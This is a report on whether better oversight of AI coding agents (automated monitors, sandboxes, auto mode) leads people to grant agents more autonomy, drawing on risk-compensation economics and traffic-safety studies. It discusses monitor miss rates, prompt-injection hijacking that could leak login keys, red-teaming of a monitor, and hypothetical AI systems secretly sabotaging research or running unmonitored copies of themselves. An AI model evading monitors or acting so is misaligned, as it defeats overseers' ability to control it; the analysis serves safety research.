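# When better oversight leads to AI agents being given more autonomy and permissions

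## How agents get permissions, and what would show that oversight widens them

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, editing files or sending messages. Developers and users decide how much an agent may do before it must stop and ask, and since 2025 they have allowed agents to do more and more without asking. Over the same period, the companies that make agents have built new ways of checking what agents do. Better checking may be one reason agents have more freedom. If so, the extra freedom offsets some of the safety that the checking provides, but how much is an open question.

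Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, went through this change in under a year. According to Anthropic's March 2026 launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the tool by default asked for approval before every file write and shell command, so a user could not start a large task and walk away. In the new mode, a second AI model did the approving. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that by August, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes ready in the morning. "Only auto mode enables this kind of workload," Zhou said. He is a satisfied customer quoted in a vendor's publicity, and his claim is not literally true, since he could have switched off all the checks and let the agent run. But Nuro's security and legal staff considered that too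 dangerous to allow, so the automated reviewer did change what the company would permit.

### What stands between an agent and an action

A permission is something an agent is technically able and allowed to do, such as open a file, use an account or run a command. Autonomy is how far the agent acts without a person deciding or approving each step. Oversight is any means by which people or other systems check, limit, interrupt or correct the agent.

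The oldest form of oversight in coding tools is the approval prompt, which asks a person to accept or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Claude Code users accept 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure does not by itself prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they examine some requests more closely than others. Reading the finished code is no substitute for approving actions because, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out, an agent's actions may have effects that never appear in the code.

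A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files, networks and commands an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. An agent hijacked by hidden instructions could send a user's login keys to an attacker if its network access were not limited, and if its file access were not limited, it could break out of the sandbox and reach the network anyway. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the mode in Claude Code determines whether the agent asks before acting, while the sandbox determines what the action can access once it runs.

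Claude Code users who tire of approval prompts can turn them off. In bypass mode, the agent acts without approval prompts or a monitor to replace them, though Claude Code still stops a short list of actions. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in this mode.

A monitor is a system, often another AI model, that reviews an agent's actions and can flag or block them. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff, and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The miss rate is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

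Whether such a monitor improves oversight depends on what it replaces. Anthropic called it a substantial improvement on bypass mode but arguably a step back from careful manual approval. Careful approval may be rare, though. Anthropic later inserted one dangerous command into the prompts shown to each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers missed 86% of these commands, while the monitor missed 11%.

Developers can write a safety case to show that such an arrangement is good enough. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the term for a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment setting. A safety case holds only within its operating limits, meaning the tasks, permissions, volume and stakes that its evidence covers.

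### Autonomy as a design decision

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy, meaning how much it does without its user, separately from its capability and environment. They define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. To show that the level can change while everything else stays the same, they take one agent, with one model and one set of tools, through all five levels on the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

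| User's role | What the user does | What the agent does with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and drives the work, calling on the agent for help | Suggests searches and summarises reports that the user opens |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any time | Reads and summarises reports while the user analyses data |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and direction but cannot take the controls | Plans and researches, asking which literature to pursue |
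| Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck or needs a sign-off | Chooses sources and data, asking for a password where it needs one |
| Observer | Reads the activity logs and holds an emergency off-switch | Produces the whole report with no input from the user |

An agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy on this scale, however capable it is. Despite its name, the approver level does not describe users who accept every command, as Claude Code's early users did. Zhou's overnight agent is much closer to that level, because it could work for hours without needing him, although he could still have interrupted it.

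Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while one with a browser, a code editor and a mail account may check in at every step. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), all at ExxonMobil companies, turn the same idea into a company procedure in *Separating Capability from Permission*. Reviewers first assess what an agent can do, which sets a ceiling. They then choose an allowed level beneath that ceiling according to the possible impact, whether the actions are reversible and who is accountable. The procedure is modeled on the ordinary workplace, where an employee may be able to do a job alone and still need someone's approval. Zheng and colleagues object that the five user roles offer no method for judging capability or consequences. Feng and colleagues' proposed autonomy certificates,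 which outside bodies would issue, are partly meant to fill that gap.

People decide how much autonomy to give an agent, and its capability alone does not determine their decision. Their reasons therefore matter to whether oversight affects autonomy.

### Four ways permissions expand

The most visible change is that agents work unattended for longer. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

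Agents can also gain access to more systems. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent. The last group grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Stein estimated use from downloads, so the figures measure what people installed rather than what agents did with it.

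Agents can also take more actions in total without any single agent getting more freedom. Zhou usually runs three or four sessions in parallel, and Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees.

Finally, agents can be given higher-stakes permissions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that the company now routinely gives its agents enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier. Stein found that most tools for taking action are still for medium-stakes work such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions are a fast-growing exception.

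These four do not always move together. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for short jobs but checks each step by hand when a session touches production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. He accepts more autonomy only where the stakes are lower. A sandbox can allow a similar trade, since an agent that can reach less may need less watching. Because any single measure of autonomy will miss part of this, this report uses "exposure" to cover both how much an agent is used and how much is at stake, that is, the number of actions, their reach and the harm they could do.

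### Why the cause matters

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one in 10,000 does damage, which averages one harmful action every ten days. A monitor that halves the risk per action reduces this to one every twenty days. If people respond by letting the agent take 2,000 actions a day, the rate returns to one every ten days, and if the new actions can do more damage, the expected damage is greater than it was without the monitor. The users are then no safer, though they get twice as much work done, which may well be worth having.

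If use would have doubled anyway, there would have been a harmful action every five days without the monitor, so the monitor has halved the total. The before-and-after figures are the same whether or not the monitor caused the extra use, so anyone writing a safety case that credits the monitor with reducing risk has to take a position on which is true.

Risk compensation is riskier behaviour that people adopt because something has become safer. Makers of agents openly describe something like it as a benefit. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, present the automated reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as expanding what Codex can do without human intervention. With the reviewer on, Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval. The paper establishes that OpenAI built the reviewer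 partly to widen autonomy, but not how much autonomy users would have granted without it.

### Other reasons autonomy might rise

People may trust agents with longer jobs simply because the models have improved. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence that this is only part of the explanation. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, growing smoothly rather than jumping with each new model. This evidence is suggestive at best, because users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would smooth out any jump. The growth does not fit the oversight explanation neatly either, because it came before auto mode, although Claude Code's sandbox had arrived in October 2025.

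Users also tend to give agents more autonomy as they get used to them. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The increase could reflect trust that the agent has earned, or fatigue, and we can't tell which from these figures alone.

Competition is harder to observe. Anthropic launched its automated reviewer in March 2026, and OpenAI followed in April. In October, GitHub (2026) made a similar feature generally available in its Copilot coding assistant. A language model lets clearly safe requests proceed and refers the rest to the user. The three companies may have been racing to interrupt users less, but the timing fits equally well with each finding at about the same time that models had become good enough to do the reviewing.

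Agents can also get more permissions when a developer changes a default. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began starting new sessions in auto mode on most of its individual and team plans. Many users will have gained a more autonomous agent that day without deciding anything. Anthropic justified the change by its tests of the monitor, so a change of default can be how better oversight leads to more autonomy.

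Greater autonomy can also lead to more oversight. OpenAI built its reviewer in part because users were already avoiding the prompts, either by switching to full access or by writing rules so broad that they approved almost anything. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who develop agent products, reports that efforts to make a product more agentic created new risks. Developers then tried to contain those risks by adding human oversight and restricting what the agent could do, which narrowed its autonomy.

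### Three tests

If better oversight does widen permissions, three things should be visible in the evidence.

If better oversight widens permissions, autonomy should rise faster after oversight improves than it did before. Agent use is growing everywhere, so an increase will follow almost any safety feature, and a convincing case needs a record of the earlier trend. It also needs data on which mode users started in. Switching from manual approval to auto mode gives an agent more autonomy, but switching from bypass mode, which Gusto's engineers were tempted to use, adds a monitor and may give the agent no more autonomy than it had.

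Autonomy should also rise more where oversight improved more. Comparing people who chose a monitor with people who did not is not enough to test this. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more code changes, but keen users may have adopted the mode first. The staggered rollout looks more promising, since business customers on the Enterprise plan kept the old default for a while after August. But those customers could already switch auto mode on, so the comparison would mostly measure the effect of the default. To isolate the effect of oversight, the monitor would have to improve while the default stayed the same. Something close to this happened when Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the monitor with synthetic examples and Anthropic strengthened it in response, cutting its miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. If users knew about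 the improvement and believed in it, longer agent runs afterwards would suggest that better oversight increases autonomy.

Lastly, autonomy should fall when oversight gets worse. Claude Code is designed to do some of this automatically. It goes back to manual prompts after its monitor blocks three actions in a row, and it starts new sessions in manual mode if Anthropic has temporarily switched the monitor off. But these rules apply whatever users think, so what users do next is better evidence. They might go back to approving each command, or they might switch to bypass mode, in which case the agent would keep the autonomy it gained with the monitor, but without the monitoring.

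## What economic models predict when a risky technology is made safer

When someone lets an agent do more because its monitor has improved, the added risk may cancel some or all of the safety gain, or even exceed it. In a 2024 model by the economist Philip Trammell, even a developer that understands the risks perfectly can respond to safety work by taking so much more risk that a catastrophe becomes more likely. He was considering a company deciding how powerful an AI system to release, but the reasoning applies to anyone deciding how much to use something dangerous, including a user deciding what an agent may do without asking.

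### A developer chooses how much risk to take

In the model, people outside the company first do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is or how widely it deploys it. The system either causes a catastrophe or does not, and the probability of survival is

exp(−C/S)

Survival is certain if C is 0, becomes less likely as C rises, and becomes more likely as S rises. Trammell defines C = 0 as the highest level of capability that carries no risk of catastrophe, so setting C to 0 need not mean giving up AI.

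If there is no catastrophe, the developer gets a payoff of C + k. Trammell measures C by its benefit to the developer, so each extra unit is worth as much as the last. The constant k is how much better life at C = 0 is than a catastrophe, which has a payoff of 0. Most developers would presumably rather do without the technology than suffer the catastrophe, which makes k positive. The developer chooses C to maximise its expected payoff:

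exp(−C/S) · (C + k)

The derivative of this with respect to C is

exp(−C/S) · (1 − (C + k)/S)

which is positive as long as C + k is less than S, and negative after that. The best choice is therefore C = S − k, or C = 0 if S is smaller than k. Putting C = S − k back into the formula for survival gives

exp(−(S − k)/S) = exp(−1 + k/S)

If k is 0, the probability of survival is exp(−1), or about 0.37, however much safety work anyone does, because the developer raises C in exact proportion to S and cancels the whole gain. If k is positive, k/S shrinks as S grows, so more safety work makes survival less likely. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, which would mean the developer considers life without the technology worse than the catastrophe.

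If k = 1 and S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1 and survival is 0.61. Doubling S to 4 would raise survival to 0.78 if the developer kept C at 1. But with S = 4, the developer's best choice is C = 3, which lowers survival to 0.47.

The developer triples C when safety work, S, only doubles because its payoff is C + k, and k stays at 1. It raises C until one more unit would reduce its chance of survival by the same percentage as it would increase its payoff. Doubling S halves the percentage by which each unit reduces survival, so the developer keeps raising C until the percentage each unit adds to the payoff has also halved. This happens when the payoff has doubled from 2 to 4, which requires C to rise from 1 to 3.

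This raises the developer's expected payoff from 1.2 to 1.9. Anyone who shared the developer's values would welcome the safety work despite the lower chance of survival, but people who face the risk of catastrophe without getting much of the benefit would not.

### The limit on useful risk

So far C can grow without limit, which is unrealistic because an agent that already does everything its user wants done has no use for more freedom. Trammell therefore caps C. The table shows the results for k = 1 and a cap of 3.

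| Safety work S | C without a cap | Survival without a cap | C with a cap of 3 | Survival with a cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |

With the cap, more safety work makes survival less likely until the developer reaches the cap at S = 4, and more likely after that. S has to reach 6 before survival is as likely as it was at S = 2.

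Trammell thinks aviation went through something like this. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. The first safety improvements made flying popular, and so led to more crashes. Later ones made each flight much safer, and airlines did not cancel this out by flying more recklessly, because passengers would benefit very little. He expects NASCAR drivers to offset more of a safety improvement, because driving slightly faster can win the race.

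The outcome depends on how much more people would do if safety were no concern. Claude Code users who already work in bypass mode have almost no approvals left to give up, so adding a monitor should make them safer, unless they respond by giving the agent more important work. Users who check every command by hand could relax their checks much more.

The sharp turn at S = 4 comes from the simple way Trammell added the cap. He finds it more plausible that people respond less and less as they approach the cap, but never completely stop.

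### Safety work as a price cut

Trammell also describes the developer as a shopper who gives up some chance of survival in exchange for capability. When safety work doubles S, the developer can have twice as much C for the same chance of survival, which is like halving the price of capability. When carrots get cheaper, shoppers buy more of them and may end up buying fewer potatoes, so subsidising carrots would be an unwise way to get people to eat more potatoes. Similarly, safety work may lead the developer to choose so much more capability that its chance of survival falls.

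The result does not depend on the exponential formula. For example, if survival is 1 − C²/S and k is 0, the developer chooses C so that survival is two thirds, whatever S is. But the result does require safety work to be at least as useful for very capable systems as for modest ones. If the work protects only the modest system the developer was going to release anyway, the developer has no new reason to release a more dangerous one. Trammell recommends looking for such safety work. For agents, that would mean safeguards that work well for the permissions people already grant but do little for those they have so far refused.

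The developer in the basic model knows exactly how safe its system is. If it instead believes S is twice its true value, then with k = 1 and a true S of 2 it chooses C = 3, and survival is 0.22 instead of 0.61. This mistake makes the developer more reckless at every level of safety, but further safety work still changes survival in the same direction as before. That direction can change if the developer misjudges how much the further work achieves. If it underrates each improvement, it will raise C by too little to cancel the benefit, and survival can then rise even with k = 0. A developer that overrates each improvement will compensate even more than in the basic model. Trammell therefore favours safety work that people think is less effective than it is, though he admits that a developer can hardly use a safety method it does not know about.

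Trammell assumes that the developer responds to safety work at once, but real developers take time to build and release something more capable, and drivers take time to notice that their cars have become safer. Until they respond, the technology is safer. In the example with k = 1, survival would be 0.78 during the delay and fall to 0.47 only once C had reached 3. A study that ends during the delay would find little or no compensation, and Trammell warns safety researchers not to be reassured if they see no response a month after they publish.

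He does not conclude that safety work usually backfires. When researchers have measured attempts to make things safer, the attempts mostly seem to have worked. He expects compensation to be partial in most cases, because of these delays and because many people are already close to the cap.

### Do developers hold back at all?

The main objection to the model came from a reader who doubted that AI developers are far from the cap. Developers can relax only if they were holding back, and this reader saw little sign that safety concerns were restraining them. If developers would proceed at full speed regardless, safety work keeps its usual benefits because they have no caution to relax. The reader added that much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, so it may restrain the most optimistic developer, who would otherwise press on.

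Trammell largely agreed about the present. He had written that safety concerns were not keeping capabilities far below the cap, because AI systems at the time were neither very capable nor very dangerous. But he expected this to change once developers could build systems with enormous benefits and large risks. He also thought risk compensation was a reason to do more work that helps people see risks accurately.

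His forecast looks better now than it did in 2024. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for companies to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. The leaders of several rival companies supported him. A call to slow down is weaker evidence than an actual slowdown, but it suggests that safety concerns have begun to affect how fast these companies want to go.

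The objection is about how fast companies develop AI, and it is weaker for permissions, because companies and users routinely restrict agents. Nuro, for example, would not let its engineers turn off all of Claude Code's checks, and many companies keep agents away from production systems. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) offers an economic reason for this restraint. In its model, an attacker who takes over a more capable AI system does more damage only if the company has also given the system more authority. Where the possible losses are large and governance has not kept up, better AI can lead a company to deploy less of it. If its governance caught up, the company would therefore have less reason to hold back, and this is the situation in which Trammell's model predicts compensation.

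### What rivals change

The developer in Trammell's model has no competitors, but Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and three co-authors have modelled companies that race each other and must trade safety against performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* illustrates their model with an example in which a breakthrough makes it cheap to align many AI systems, and every company learns about it and uses it. Several years later in the example, the deployed systems are as risky as before, because each company has used the breakthrough to build more powerful systems in an attempt to outdo its rivals.

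This model also has a cap, called the performance boundary, at which higher performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Companies at the boundary cannot turn safety into performance, so safety improvements always reduce risk. Companies well below it may cancel out a small improvement by raising performance, and total safety rises only once an improvement is large enough to take them to the boundary. Safety research may therefore do the most good when companies care little about safety, since those companies will already be at the boundary.

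The race model paper considers a net rise in risk very unlikely in practice, whereas in Trammell's model it follows whenever k is positive and the developer is below the cap. The two disagree less than this suggests, because both results depend on the safety improvement working at all levels of performance. Trammell builds that assumption into his survival formula, while in the race model it is one of two conditions for risk to rise, the other being that a particular formula determines who wins. A reason to doubt that a given safeguard works as well for powerful systems as for modest ones is therefore also a reason to doubt that it will cause a net rise in risk.

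Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a similar conclusion about countries. When rival countries are not yet using the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer reduces the danger less than it should, or even increases it. A country that is only slightly behind a bitter enemy is also willing to cut corners to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency in individuals. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

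Competition increases risk, but it does not always make safety work less useful. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn found that firms may go on racing even when they expect the race to do more harm than good. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In Trammell's terms, a rival that will press ahead regardless reduces k, because the developer can no longer make the world safe by holding back. A developer with a low k already takes more risk, so it has less restraint to relax when the technology becomes safer.

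Competition can also increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) looks at companies that buy access to an AI model and have to pay for its safety failures. Competition among these companies generally has this effect because they will pay the model's provider more for a safer product. The danger in the race models comes from a large prize for the winner combined with damage that everyone shares.

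Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much safety work could achieve in such a race if nothing limited its speed. In the model, three labs race through the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. They take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every lab had to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, but could still race, the chance would be 54%. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, the labs would take 69 months and the chance would be 4%. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the numbers themselves. In this model safety work reduces risk, but much less than a limit on speed does. Trammell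 likewise suggests combining safety work with a cap on capability. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

Safety research can also make restraint easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can advance at any speed up to a maximum, while safety advances at a fixed fraction g of that maximum. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only while a firm is ahead of safety. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster during that time is a constant rate λ. If profits grow at a rate a when both firms race, they grow at ga when both keep pace with safety, so keeping pace lowers growth by (1 − g)a. The firms do better together by keeping pace if λ is at least as large as that reduction. For example, if racing gives 10% growth a year and g is 0.5, they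 should keep pace if the risk of disaster is 5% a year or more. If g rises to 0.8, a risk of 2% is enough.

Faster safety research therefore encourages firms to wait, because the wait is shorter. But making it less dangerous to get ahead of safety lowers λ, which makes racing more attractive. Even when safety research is very fast, at moderate levels of risk each firm may still race simply because it expects the other to.

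### When other people bear the risk

A developer that keeps the profits from a system but bears only part of the harm will release it too early from everyone else's point of view. The developer won't release a system that is very likely to cause a catastrophe, because that would be against its own interests, and a very safe system does little harm when released. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) uses the term "dangerous valley" for the range in between, where release is good for the developer and bad for society. Safety work can move a system into that range.

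Suppose a developer would gain 10 from releasing a system and lose 100 in a catastrophe, while society would gain 20 and lose 1,000. The developer will release the system once the chance of catastrophe is below about 10%, but society would want to wait until it is below about 2%. If safety work cuts the chance from 15% to 5%, the developer releases the system too early for society, and the actual risk rises from zero to 5%. If further work cuts the chance to 1%, the release benefits society too.

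Guest and colleagues' model requires only a single decision about whether to release a system, unlike Trammell's. They add that others who influence the decision, such as regulators, can also fall into the valley, and that a developer may enter it by accident if it overestimates how safe its system is. They still consider alignment work extremely valuable and think governments can manage the problem, for instance by requiring a licence to release risky systems.

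### When one party's safety work replaces another's

The developer in Trammell's model does no safety work of its own. If it did, it could respond to other people's safety work by doing less. Economists call this crowding out, and Trammell distinguishes it from risk compensation because it can happen without the developer making its system more capable. The two can happen together, as when a company buys a better monitor, then gives an agent more permissions and stops reviewing the agent's work.

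Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a safety rule can cause crowding out. They consider a company that makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. Each can make the final product safer, at a cost that rises with the square of the safety it adds. The two companies share the product's revenue, which equals its safety.

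With an equal split and no regulation, each company adds 0.25, for a total safety level of 0.50. A regulator then bars the specialist from selling anything with a safety level below 0.49. The product already meets this standard, but the rule lets the maker of the general-purpose model add nothing, because the specialist must then supply the whole 0.49 itself. The maker's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25, the specialist's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing, and the product's safety level drops from 0.50 to 0.49.

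By the same formulas, with the same equal split, a weaker minimum of 0.38 would do more damage, reducing safety from 0.50 to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version of the model, for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some minimum below the unregulated level of safety will reduce safety. Suitable minimum standards for both companies can instead make the product safer and both companies more profitable, since neither can then leave the safety work to the other.

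### Failures that nobody sees

People also learn how dangerous a technology is from its failures, and successful safety work leaves fewer failures to learn from. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in 2025 about AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they have goals their developers did not intend. If researchers are succeeding at alignment, he argued, control makes little difference. If they are failing, control may prevent the medium-sized disasters that would have alarmed the public, but not the largest ones. Society would probably have stopped most of the medium-sized ones anyway and learned from them.

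Kulveit compared control to a dam that holds back the floods that come every one, five or ten years, but not the flood that comes every fifty. The dam makes people feel safe, so they build houses near the river, and the fifty-year flood then does more damage than it would have without the dam. In Trammell's terms, the dam makes people overestimate S. Kulveit did not expect AI companies to correct this mistake, because a company that contained a dangerous failure would probably announce only that its safety systems had worked as designed.

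Guest and colleagues had made a similar point about Sydney, the Bing chatbot whose strange and hostile behaviour made news in 2023. Microsoft could apparently have prevented much of that behaviour with existing methods. They suggested that the world may have been better off because Microsoft didn't, since the episode drew attention to alignment without doing much harm.

Several people disagreed with Kulveit. The most detailed reply was that looking for dangerous behaviour is surely a better way to find evidence of it than not looking. An AI system that secretly sabotaged its developer's research, or ran an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's computers, would do so out of public view, so if the company did not catch it, nobody would. The same critic doubted that Sydney had done much to motivate society, and expected few fatal accidents until AI systems had a real chance of taking over,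 when a warning would come too late.

Kulveit answered that a warning inside a company does not warn the public, and asked whether any AI company would shut itself down if it caught its new model sabotaging its work. He expected failures of all sizes, many of them visible from outside. He noted that aviation became safe through regulation that followed fatal crashes, even where experts already knew about the problems.

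Another critic objected that it is wrong to let people suffer a disaster because preventing it might make them careless later. Kulveit replied that he was not asking anyone to create warnings on purpose. The critic had understood that but thought choosing not to prevent a disaster was bad enough.

Kulveit's argument is strongest for failures that the public would otherwise have noticed and that companies would rather hide. It is weak for sabotage inside a company, which would give the public no warning anyway. The argument also depends on companies hiding the failures they have contained, so a company could largely answer it by publishing those failures in enough detail for outsiders to judge how serious they would have been.

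## Measured risk compensation in driving, sport and aviation

Trammell expected people to offset only part of most safety improvements by taking more risks. Economists and traffic researchers have tried to measure how much people offset since the 1970s, mostly by studying drivers. Their estimates range from about a fifth of the safety gain to all of it.

### Car safety rules and seat belts

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels, stronger windscreens and dual brakes compulsory in new cars. The economist Sam Peltzman used accident data from 1947 to 1972 to estimate the effect. He estimated how deaths depended on income, alcohol, speed, young drivers and the cost of accidents in the years before the rules, then projected how many people would have died if the rules had not been introduced. The actual number of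 deaths was about the same as his projection. He concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

The economist David Henderson explains on Econlib that fewer car occupants had died, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists had. Peltzman's tentative explanation was that better-protected drivers drove more aggressively. The abstract of Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) describes the evidence more cautiously, as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

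Peltzman compared actual deaths with a forecast, so a forecast that was too low would have hidden lives saved by the rules. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, called his conclusions unwarranted and found no empirical support for his theory of driver behaviour. In *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), Robertson used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978, allowing for vehicle type and age, and linked the rules to about 37,000 fewer deaths. Regulated cars also killed somewhat fewer pedestrians and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's explanation predicts that they would kill more. But Robertson measured occupant deaths per mile driven, which would not reveal any extra driving that safer cars encouraged.

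A literature review by Vrolix (2006), *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, describes a later re-analysis whose findings fall between the two. Crandall and Graham (1984) extended Peltzman's data to 1981 and accounted for more factors, such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some sign that the rules had increased pedestrian and cyclist deaths, but by much less than the number of lives saved inside cars.

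Studies of seat-belt laws mostly show the same pattern. After Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They did not rule out other causes for the increases. Evans and Graham (1991) compared US states between 1975 and 1987 and found that belt laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8%. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for something else, pedestrian deaths rose by 8.7% and cyclist deaths by 14.3%. The laws still saved lives overall, because far fewer pedestrians and cyclists die than car occupants.

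In an experiment by Janssen (1994), people who did not normally wear a seat belt drove faster when they wore one for a 105 km motorway drive in the Netherlands. In a follow-up study, new belt wearers still drove faster and were also more inclined to follow other cars closely.

### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

People who buy safer cars may already be more careful drivers, just as people who switch on an automated reviewer may already be keen users of agents. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. The study tested the theory of risk homeostasis, which holds that people adjust their behaviour to return to a level of risk they accept. If so, better brakes should not reduce accidents in the long run.

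The drivers with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Vrolix reports that they also drove faster, took sharper turns, stayed in their lanes less accurately and got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a crash.

That looks like complete compensation only if all crashes count equally. Leonard Evans points out in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented, so total harm probably fell. But Vrolix describes a further year of data from the same taxi company that showed no difference in severity.

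Evans, who worked at General Motors, also compared seven of the company's models that gained anti-lock brakes between 1991 and 1992. On wet roads, the cars with the new brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car in front and 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The increase in rear impacts could have happened without anyone driving more recklessly, because a car that stops faster is harder for the driver behind to avoid, especially if that driver has ordinary brakes. A safety measure can therefore lose part of its benefit without any risk compensation, so crash totals alone are not enough to identify risk compensation.

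The extra risk can also fall on the car's own occupants. Farmer and colleagues (1997), whose work Vrolix also reviews, found that cars with anti-lock brakes were in fewer crashes that killed people outside the car and more that killed people inside it.

### Racing drivers

Ordinary traffic varies with the weather, the road and the driver, which makes small changes in behaviour hard to detect. Stock-car racing varies much less, and every accident is recorded. In *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (Insurance Journal, 2007), Russell Sobel said that he and his co-author could study "the same drivers, on the same tracks" as the cars became safer.

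In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007), Sobel and Nesbit found strong evidence that NASCAR drivers compensate for safer cars, but the effect was modest. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), they used data from 1972 to 1993 and found that making cars 10% safer led to about 2% more reckless driving. If injuries rise in proportion to reckless driving, they fall by about 8% instead of 10% (0.90 × 1.02 ≈ 0.92), so drivers cancel about a fifth of the gain. This estimate is low for a sport in which Trammell expected heavy compensation.

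Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied one large safety improvement in motor racing, a compulsory head and neck restraint for drivers. It almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but accidents per race rose, and so did the risk to spectators and pit crews. Since every driver had to wear the restraint, other changes in the sport at the time may have contributed to the extra accidents.

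Formula One drivers seem to have compensated more. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* concludes that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 did not, on average, change the number of driver casualties. Because results differ so much between two kinds of motor racing, a percentage from either is a poor guide to what users of AI agents will do.

### Hedlund's four conditions

In a lecture published in 2000, the injury-prevention researcher James Hedlund reviewed the evidence on risk compensation. According to Vrolix, Hedlund argued that people are likely to compensate for a safety measure if they notice it, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behaviour and they are free to change it.

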